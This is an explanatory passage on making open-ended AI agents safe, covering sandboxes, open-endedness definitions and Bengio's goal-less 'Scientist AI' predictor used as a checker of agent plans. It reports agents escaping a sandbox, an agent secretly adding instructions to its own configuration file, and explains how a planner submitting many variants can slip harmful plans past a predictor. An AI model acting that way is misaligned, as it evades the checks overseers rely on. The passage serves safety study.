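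A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do while people are still learning how it behaves. Cloos and colleagues began using one after their early island agents strayed outside the simulation. A sandbox only works if the agent can't get out, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way out. An agent that behaves well in a sandbox may also behave badly elsewhere, because it has different opportunities there.

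Records make it possible to trace a problem and undo some of it. In another OpenClaw case that Sheth and colleagues cite, the agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If the owner had kept a copy of the file from each night, there would be fourteen edits to check. Testing the middle version first and then halving the range each time would find the edit responsible in at most four tests, provided that the behaviour reappeared reliably. Sheth and colleagues doubt that it would in an open-ended system, where small differences can build up and the environment that shaped the agent may be hard to recreate. Restoring the old file also would not reverse effects outside it, such as a sent email or oil in a pond.

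### Can an open-ended system be made safe?

All these measures are harder to apply to a system designed to keep producing things nobody expected. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish between what the designers hope for, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control and value art. An artificial system could likewise produce agents whose aims match neither the designers' hopes nor the rewards. The researchers see reasons to doubt that anyone could predict the results from the starting conditions, but think there may be larger regularities to exploit. They also argue that departing from the original reward is not always bad, since much of what people value came from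 doing so.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the property in terms of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later item T′ with a larger expected error, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
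- **Learnability:** seeing more items reduces the expected error, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended because it has to discover things that are not in any existing dataset. They want safety research to proceed alongside the development of open-ended systems, and they say that, at a minimum, people must be able to understand and guide such a system if it is to be built. But they say nobody yet knows how to direct one towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

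One argument is that safety and open-endedness support each other. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they can't learn from it, so by definition it is no longer open-ended for human observers. However, this definition would not stop anyone from building such a system.

Sheth and colleagues use the same definition to argue for more caution. If less predictable items always follow, a safety check made today may not apply to them. They describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. As evidence that growth can outpace protection, they cite reports that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users within 60 days and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public collection of add-on skills.

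The definition does not imply the trade-off, though it is plausible as a general tendency. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that experts could not predict but could learn from. None of those strategies was dangerous, because the program could only place stones on a board. Unpredictable behaviour can be safe if the possible actions are harmless, and a shield works on the same principle. Restricting actions helps much less when the product itself may be dangerous, such as a computer program or the recipe for a new chemical. A shield could keep a research agent inside its laboratory but could not stop it from writing down a discovery that somebody else could misuse.

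The two groups of researchers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sheth and colleagues accept weaker guarantees in art and games, and say they do not want to constrain open-ended research broadly. They mainly call for safety measures to be in place before deployment in settings where failures could be severe or irreversible. They reject the view that groups of agents will regulate themselves, because cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, unconstrained run.

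### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building the most capable part of the system without any goals. They call this part Scientist AI. One component generates theories that would explain the available evidence, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. It treats "someone wrote that the pond is safe" as an observation and "the pond is safe" as a separate claim whose probability it has to estimate. This distinction is meant to prevent it from imitating the aims and falsehoods in human writing.

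Such a predictor could help scientists directly or check an agent's actions. When the truck proposes a route, the predictor could estimate the probability that the oil will harm the animals, and ordinary code could block the route if that probability exceeds 1%. If the estimate is 0.6% but the true probability might be as high as 1.5%, a cautious system would block the route. Unlike a shield, the predictor can account for the bird at b5 even if nobody has listed it, as long as its knowledge of the world covers nesting birds and the question about harm is broad enough to include them.

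Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove, under stated assumptions, that:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many false assurances that fit together, and that C should be modest because training never rewards the consequences of an answer.

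The proof does not establish the sizes of C and R, which depend on these arguments, and no finished system exists in which to measure them. The step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements. The bound does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents built around the predictor. Bengio and his co-authors accept that a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network remains a concern, but they argue that it would have to show up in the predictor's explanations or in a pattern of errors that would be penalised.

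The most practical objection is that people want AI to take actions as well as make predictions. A predictor without goals is less useful for this, and putting the goals back takes very little code. A program could query the predictor for the truck move most likely to lead to the factory, make that move, enter the new position and repeat the process. This program would be a planning agent, with the predictor as its world model. According to the 2025 paper, feeding the system's outputs and new observations into the next question would make it an agent, and asking it for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals.

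Even so, an agent built this way would have one advantage over a language model trained to act, because its goal would be written in the surrounding program, where people could read it, rather than learned in training. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, an "Engineer AI" that designs things and produces proofs of their safety is feasible too. Ordinary software could check the proofs, which is easier than finding them. But both systems would depend on an accurate world model, so a proof about the truck's brakes would be worth little if the model had the wrong road surface.

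A predictor that checks an agent's plans also has to remain reliable when the agent submits many of them. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the errors are independent and the agent submits 1,000 harmful variations, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a planner that searches for an approved plan will find the predictor's mistakes as well as good plans. The software around the predictor could reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and alerting a person after several refusals.

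*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with controls that are at least partly independent of it. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the system compares the predicted risks with fixed thresholds before allowing the change. Engineers could also run the patch in a sandbox first and keep the old version ready to restore, so a wrong prediction alone would not cause lasting damage.
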